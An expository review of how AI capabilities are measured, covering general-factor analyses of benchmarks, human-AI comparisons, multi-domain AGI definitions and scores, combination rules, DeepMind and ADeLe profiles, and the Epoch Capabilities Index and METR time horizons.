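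Krakauer's April 2026 paper is mainly about how the general factor changes over time. It covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58 per cent of the scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component of those scores explained 90 per cent of the variance, far more than g does in humans.

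Krakauer then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period of AI development separately:

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance | Smallest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 50% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 25% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 33% |

Krakauer reads this as the rise and fall of a general factor. While every company relied on bigger models and more data, all abilities improved together. Then companies began to specialize, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer, appeared in the last period.

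Four models are far too few to establish the fall to 64 per cent. Part of the problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the scores of three models can vary in at most two independent directions, so one of these must account for at least half the variance. Krakauer calls the result for the last period descriptive because four models are too few for a significance test. In the periods with seven or eight models, the first component is statistically significant and the second is not. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a cumulative pool, the first component's share peaked at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and had fallen only to 93.3 per cent by the end.

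The 90 per cent figure also has a confound that human studies lack. Later models are better at everything because companies build them to be, which alone would make benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive. So improvement over time inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

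Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models improve at one ability at the expense of another. With the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations turn negative, and the average is −0.24. But five equally correlated tests would give almost the same average, because removing their first component leaves every pair correlated at exactly −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlate at −0.80. This suggests there may be two kinds of skill, though the data again cover only 19 models.

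### Size, "Claudiness" and what the factor means

One known source of the general factor in language models is their size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size predicts performance so strongly that the factors researchers extract are little more than stand-ins for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The first component accounted for 39 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Once they removed the effect of size, its share fell to 27 per cent. Enlarging a model therefore raises many abilities together, but this reflects how companies make language models and has no counterpart in a human population.

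Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations of why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all together because customers want all of them. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. The older dispute about g is similar, except that there the contingent explanation is that separate abilities rise together through child development, not company spending.

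In its own analysis, Epoch found that the first component captured about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that abilities can improve at different rates when a developer favours some of them.

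### Why studies find one, two or three factors

Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, and Epoch found one dimension and a borderline second. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. All of them could be right about their own data. The ADeLe Team, researchers who build ability profiles of AI models, attributes the disagreement mostly to changes in the population of models and to narrow sets of tests.

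Factor analysis works only on differences between test-takers. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, grammar doesn't vary and can't show up as a factor, however much it matters. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks, so testing a hundred language models without hands would never reveal a factor for handling objects, and an analyst might conclude that the models differ along a single dimension called general intelligence. Psychologists can refine their tests over decades because human populations are stable enough, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

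The number of factors also depends on the method of analysis. A common rule keeps any component that carries more variance than a single test. A second component in one of Krakauer's analyses meets this rule but fails a stricter check that compares it with randomly shuffled data. Analysts can also "rotate" factors, redistributing the same variance so that each factor lines up with a few tests. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 99 chimpanzees in which the general factor seemed to be missing after rotation but was clearly there without it. Counting factors therefore can't settle how many kinds of intelligence there are.

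### Whether one factor ranks humans and machines together

The comparisons so far are among people, among animals or among models. Calling a machine "smarter than humans" requires one factor that ranks humans and machines together, and a general factor within each group doesn't guarantee that. For example, height and weight correlate among people and among ladders, but a ladder that is taller than a person can still weigh less.

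*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that g describes a population, not an individual. Ability scores estimated from one population can't properly be compared with those from another, even if both took the same tests. Researchers must first establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, treats this as necessary for any valid comparison.

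Hou and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt that abilities are related in AI models as they are in humans. Among their models, scores for repeating lists of digits correlate at 0.44 with scores on the Stroop task, which requires naming a word's colour and ignoring what it says. Among humans the correlation is 0.06. The models also repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for humans, but reversed three-digit lists correctly only 61 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for humans. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the task wasn't really testing their memory. The same test can therefore measure different abilities in the two groups. These were open models, many of them small, and stronger ones may do better, but larger models in the sample were not consistently closer to humans.

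In August 2026 researchers tried the comparison directly by adding nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers in a model based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores didn't fit on a single axis. Average people are almost perfect on simple visual physics puzzles and do well on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, where many AI models struggle. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled people from other fields got 22 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Experts in the relevant field got 81 per cent, and the best AI model got about 95. To make the scores fit one axis, the researchers had to leave out eight of the benchmarks that humans find easy.

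They then gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one and let each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. The four-axis version predicted scores it hadn't seen much better than the single index did. The best AI models and the human groups compared as follows at the end of August 2026:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI models against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
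| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, as the newest models never took them |

In these results, neither the best AI models nor human experts were better at every ability, so ranking the two depended on how much weight each ability was given. The general factor among AI models did not extend to a scale that includes humans.

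The four axes are not firmly established. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, and without extra assumptions repeated runs produced different axes. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, which partly explains the neat order among the human groups. In four of the ten final runs, the best AI models were still below average people on fluid intelligence. The models' lead in science also depends heavily on breadth of recall, because no human expert has studied every field on the test. These doubts apply more to where the groups stand on each axis than to the failure of the single axis, which is visible in the raw scores.

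The failure may also be temporary. If recent trends continued, AI would pass committees of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027 and the best individual performers on the fluid axis by mid-2028. A machine ahead on every axis would dominate those people, even if its own abilities had never risen together.

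## Classifying intelligence along several dimensions

If a single scale can't measure both humans and AI models, researchers can divide intelligence into several abilities and score each one separately. They then need evidence for choosing one division over another, and they have to decide whether to combine the scores into one.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed the best-known division in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He listed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. Gardner looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy while sparing the rest, that some prodigies have to an extraordinary degree,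 and that plausibly evolved separately. He didn't derive the list from test scores, and he doesn't add the intelligences up into a single score.

Gardner regards the intelligences as largely independent, but the evidence for that is weak. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Scores on the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests were strongly related to a general factor, while scores on the bodily and musical tests were less so. Gardner replied that the tests relied too much on language and logic, which would make the scores correlate even if the intelligences were independent. He may be partly right, but showing that they are independent would require better tests on which the scores correlate only weakly.

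A stroke can take away speech and leave musical ability intact, so the two must depend on partly different regions of the brain. This doesn't show that the two abilities vary independently from person to person. Hearts and lungs are separate organs, and either can fail first, yet people with strong hearts tend to have good lungs. Independence may describe machines better, since an engineer can build a system that composes music and does nothing else.

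### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Psychologists who design intelligence tests mostly rely on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which includes both separate abilities and a general factor, g. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, used on new problems, from crystallized knowledge, built up through experience. John Horn extended the list. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores in a 1993 book, and Kevin McGrew later merged Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out the three layers of the merged theory: g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as visual processing and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

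The divisions come from factor analysis. When some tests correlate more strongly than g alone would explain, psychologists group them under a broad ability. This is much better evidence than Gardner had. Nearly all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the CHC scheme, explicitly or not. The top layer is the most disputed, because Carroll accepted that g exists and Horn never did. A tester can report a profile of broad abilities, an overall score or both.

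### A percentage for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include McGrew, adapts this hierarchy to machines. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a model with full marks in all of them counts as AGI. The scores below are for two older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

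| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
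| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to the colour of an image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

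People assign the marks by judging whether a system can do each kind of task, so two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach over a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure, and because graders can then use the best tests available. Companies sometimes train models on questions much like those in a test, so graders should also try rephrased or similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time someone uses it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that takes weeks.

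The total score depends on how the domains are divided. CHC theory treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight, and GPT-5 does badly on both halves. If they had kept it whole and weighted the nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and the general argument that all weightings are arbitrary applies here too. They also leave out smell, touch and bodily movement because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs.

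No model later than GPT-5 seems to have been scored by this method. The Hendrycks and colleagues website gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses their published table. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. There is some evidence on single skills, such as adaptation (inferring unstated rules from feedback), for which GPT-5 got no marks. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar by putting a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. So the 57 per cent no longer describes the best AI,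 but the size of the difference is unknown.

### How the rule of combination decides the result

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this. A harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is stricter still. Three invented systems show the effect:

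| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| All ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first system is most of the way to AGI by one rule but has made no progress by another. The second system scores higher than the third on the first two means and lower on the last. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a version of the first case, noting that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with using an average.

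Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all these means into one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

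Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although one of its ten scores is zero. The result is above zero only because the calculation replaces that zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a billionth would give 8 per cent, and a true zero would give 0. The averaged score of 24 per cent is less sensitive to this substitution, since a true zero lowers it only to about 22, but it depends on the range of p. Over half of that range, a single zero makes the score zero or nearly zero. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead would give about 46 per cent.

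Fourati supports the score of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support because there is no reason the share of puzzles a model solves should equal its average score over ten domains, and a different set of puzzles would have given a different share.

In another of Fourati's examples, GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rises from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the coherence measure more than doubles, to about 55. Such a large increase is reasonable if most valuable work needs lasting memory as well as every other ability, because a system missing one ability would then do the whole job badly. If different jobs need different abilities, a gap in one domain affects only the jobs that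 use it, and the arithmetic mean is the better guide.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely one divides the domains. GPT-5's 60 per cent for auditory processing combines full marks for recognizing speech with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. Taking the geometric mean of those parts, as Fourati also does, reduces the 60 per cent to almost zero. Any system or person will score zero somewhere if the categories are narrow enough. A blind mathematician with full marks in every other domain would score 90 by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the geometric mean, and it is hard to accept 0 as a measure of that person's general intelligence.

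### Levels and profiles at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can handle. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the paper's six levels of performance: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Competent, expert and virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a single task or a small group of tasks, and a general version.

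The scheme therefore classifies Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and the first ChatGPT as an emerging general system. It doesn't rank either above the other, because Deep Blue performs better while ChatGPT does more, and the scheme has no rule for trading performance against generality. Someone still has to decide how many tasks make a system general. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper kept general AI at the emerging level.

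In March 2026 the company published a more detailed scheme. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties, drawing on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as on test scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. To evaluate an AI system, they propose a protocol with three stages:

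1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and outsiders should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of abilities with no overall score. A weakness stays visible, and evaluators don't have to decide how much memory should count relative to reasoning. They still face a smaller version of the same problem, because they must combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues do not specify a method for doing so.

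They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would pass that test. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system could therefore fail the test and still be more consistently able than most people in the sample.

The paper gives profiles only for made-up systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the biggest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes to people who designed tests for them.

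Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, since customers will use it that way. This makes some results hard to interpret. For example, when a model looks up a historical date on the internet, its answer shows its ability to search rather than its memory. The researchers ask that the people in the comparison sample at least have the same tools as the system.

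### Rating tasks by their demands

A profile describes strengths and weaknesses but doesn't say whether a system can do a particular job. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", does this by rating tasks and systems on the same scales. The ADeLe Team begins with 18 capabilities, such as reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and the method then works roughly like this:

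1. Experts write a scale for each capability, which describes what a task at each level demands.
2. Evaluators use the scales to rate thousands of tasks on all 18 capabilities.
3. A model attempts the tasks, and researchers plot its success rate at each level of demand. The curve usually falls as demand rises.
4. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds about half the time.
5. To predict whether the model can do a new task, researchers compare the task's demands with the model's abilities.

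Suppose a model reaches level 5 in chemistry and level 3 in reasoning. It will probably succeed at a task that requires level 4 chemistry and level 2 reasoning, and probably fail one that requires level 2 chemistry and level 5 reasoning. An ordinary benchmark would combine the two results into a single score of 50 per cent.

ADeLe has the advantage that its predictions can be proved wrong. The team tested them on 15 language models by comparing tasks that a model solved with tasks that it failed, and checking how often the method had given the solved task a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right half the time. On kinds of task it had not seen before, the method was right 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The team argues that the Hendrycks and DeepMind schemes cannot predict or explain nearly as much, because they don't rate tasks and systems on the same scales.

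These 15 models include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and all of them are now old. The first version of ADeLe, from March 2025, covers only language models, and the team acknowledges that it needs updating for systems that see, use computers or control robots. In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a simpler set of scales, in which experts assign levels to AI directly. The ADeLe Team considers this less reliable than using test results but possibly useful to policymakers.

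### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks in what way a machine could exceed humans, and gives three answers:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. It helps most with problems that split into parts, as companies and research communities already show on a smaller scale.
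- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far smarter in kind, as humans are compared with chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees with a thousand years to spare would not prove a theorem.

Bostrom's evidence consists of conceptual comparisons between humans and other animals and between computer hardware and neurons. He uses no test scores. He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the technology for the other two, so the distinction matters mostly for what a system can do at first.

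The human-based schemes can measure almost none of this. In the AGI score, a machine that works ten thousand times faster than a person can earn at most the same 10 points for speed as a quick human, and a mathematician of unprecedented ability can earn at most 10 for mathematics. DeepMind's percentiles can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it alongside each of them. Tests designed for one person at a time aren't suited to a thousand copies of a model that share the work.

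### Whether human categories fit machines

The classifications rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Classification | What it divides | Basis for the divisions | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Human talents, including bodily ones | Brain damage, prodigies, evolution | None |
| CHC | Human mental abilities, in three layers | Correlations between human test scores | Profile, total or both |
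| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains adapted from CHC | Same as CHC | A percentage |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Definition | One of six levels, narrow or general |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | Research on human cognition | Profile only |
| ADeLe Team | 18 capabilities and the demands of tasks | Expert scales, checked by prediction | Profile only |
| Bostrom | Ways of exceeding humans | Conceptual argument | None |

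A common objection to the human-based schemes is that categories that describe people may not describe machines. This applies especially to CHC theory, because factor analysis misses any ability that all the test-takers share. For example, nearly every healthy adult can remember what happened the day before, but a machine may not be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this ability, but their list may omit other shared skills. Todd suspects that even a score of 100 per cent on their test wouldn't amount to AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test.

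A study cited in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives more evidence that human tests can mean something different for machines. The study ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests. The ranking didn't match how the models behaved on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The sexism and racism results are weaker evidence against tests of ability, because a model can easily misreport its attitudes in a questionnaire but can't fake a correct proof in the same way.

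*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives Hendrycks and colleagues credit for borrowing domains from a theory that they can't rewrite to suit the latest model. But they still chose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight the domains and what memory aids to allow, and any of these choices could decide whether a system passes.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that their paper defines human-level AI. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that AI already has abilities people lack, such as taking in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They therefore classify what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does so. For example, they don't split memory into short-term and long-term, because that division may be peculiar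 to the brain. They present their list as a starting point, and admit that researchers haven't yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

These replies succeed if the question is whether a machine has matched humans, because the standard then has to be human. A machine that can't plan or learn has failed to match us, however strange its other abilities are. The replies are less convincing as a guide to what a machine can do, because a profile built only from human faculties would miss other abilities that could make the machine dangerous or useful. The ADeLe Team has a better answer to that question. It found that the initial choice of categories matters little, provided that researchers test which ones predict success and keep those. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, drop human psychology altogether and sort agents by qualities such as autonomy and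 consistency over time.

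## Why intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement

Dividing intelligence into separate abilities doesn't give any of them a unit of measurement. Scores for mathematics, like exam marks, can rank two systems without showing that one is twice as good as the other. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI supports such claims. A good y-axis (the vertical axis of a chart) for AI would be an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement.

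### From a score to what people care about

Lewis breaks measurement into two steps. The first goes from a score to the trait being tested, such as from exam marks to mathematical skill. The second goes from that trait to whatever people care about, such as useful research.

A ranking can remain informative after both steps even if each correlation is imperfect. Suppose exam marks correlate at 0.8 with skill at mathematics, and skill correlates at 0.8 with success in a research job. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated and marks, skill and success all follow bell curves, marks correlate at 0.64 with success. In a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher mark will then be more successful about 72 per cent of the time.

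Saying how much more of a quality one person has than another requires a measure that matches the quality almost exactly. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures nearly what people mean by "fast". But a footballer who runs 10 per cent faster isn't 10 per cent better at football. Exam marks give different ratios depending on how they are compared. A pupil with 6 right answers out of 10 has 1.5 times as many as a pupil with 4, but 2.25 times the odds of a right answer (6 to 4, compared with 4 to 6).

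Chess ratings are based on odds like these, and they work because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. But the best chess programs never lose to humans, so their odds are infinite, though few people would call them infinitely better.

For AI, the second step may follow a different curve for different jobs. Nearly all the value of an autopilot lies in getting the last fraction of a per cent right, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough in just 1 per cent of its attempts would already transform research. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues similarly that a model that solves half of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, isn't halfway to automating mathematics, and that a sudden jump in score might come from one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Sometimes it is unclear even which model ranks higher. Of two Gemini 3 models from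 Google, one solved about 40 per cent of the ordinary problems and 20 per cent of the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because all very weak models score near 0 per cent and all very strong ones near 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, uses their equation:

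score = σ(α(C − D))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| score | The share of a benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1 |
| C | The model's capability |
| D | The benchmark's difficulty; a model with C equal to D scores 50 per cent |
| α | The slope: how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own difficulty |
| σ | The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

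A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so it makes no sense to call one model 10 per cent more capable than another on this index. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150.

Differences on the index look more meaningful, but they depend on the choice of curve. Take a benchmark with a slope of 1. A model 2 units above its difficulty scores σ(2), or 88 per cent, and a model 1 unit below scores σ(−1), or 27 per cent, so the index puts the two models 3 units apart. A different curve would give different distances:

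| Improvement in score | Size on a straight line | Size on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 23 points | 1.0 units |
| 50% to 88% | 38 points | 2.0 units |
| 50% to 80% | 30 points | 1.4 units |
| 80% to 95% | 15 points | 1.6 units |

Going from 50 to 80 per cent is twice as big an improvement as going from 80 to 95 on the straight line, but a smaller one on the logistic curve. We can't tell from the data which is right. Lewis notes that a straight line with flat ends fits Epoch's scores as well as the logistic curve does, with each explaining between 86 and 87 per cent of the variation.

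Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since any sensible curve would give much the same overall result. He worries more about the equation's assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. The scores need that assumption to do more than rank the models, but it can also make changes in the benchmarks look like changes in AI. The index seems to speed up in mid-2024, when companies were introducing reasoning models. Researchers were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. AI may have improved faster, or the tests may have shifted towards what the new models did best. Lewis calls the evidence for the second explanation far from conclusive, but the question matters because Ho and colleagues hope to use the index to warn of faster progress. In their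 simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures ability in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

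1. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, and estimates the time where it has no reliable results.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80.

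Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

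In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

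The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

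The unit also depends on which humans METR times. It uses professionals who come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from their daily work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

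Even a tenfold increase in time horizon isn't always the same achievement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them about 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

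### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upward

Charts of the Epoch index show nearly steady progress, while METR's horizon shoots upward. Both can describe the same progress. The curve that METR fits is

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the time a human needs for the task. This is Epoch's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. When log h rises steadily, h itself keeps doubling. Lewis finds that about 6 extra percentage points on METR's whole set of tasks go with one doubling. With an invented starting point, steady gains in score would look like this:

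| Score on all tasks | 40% | 46% | 52% | 58% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* named METR's horizon as one of the few measures with natural units. Lewis replies that hours of work can't be a natural unit of capability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so if capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The argument assumes that people can roughly compare gaps without a unit. Lewis thinks they often can, since nearly everyone would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

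Lewis suspects that the exponential curve mostly reflects how the time a person needs multiplies as problems get harder. For example, a child slowly works out a multiplication that an adult remembers, and the adult might need weeks for a question that a doctoral student answers quickly. Taking the logarithm of the horizon would undo this. But Lewis grants that one could instead treat time as the real measure, in which case a pupil whose marks rise steadily is getting exponentially better.

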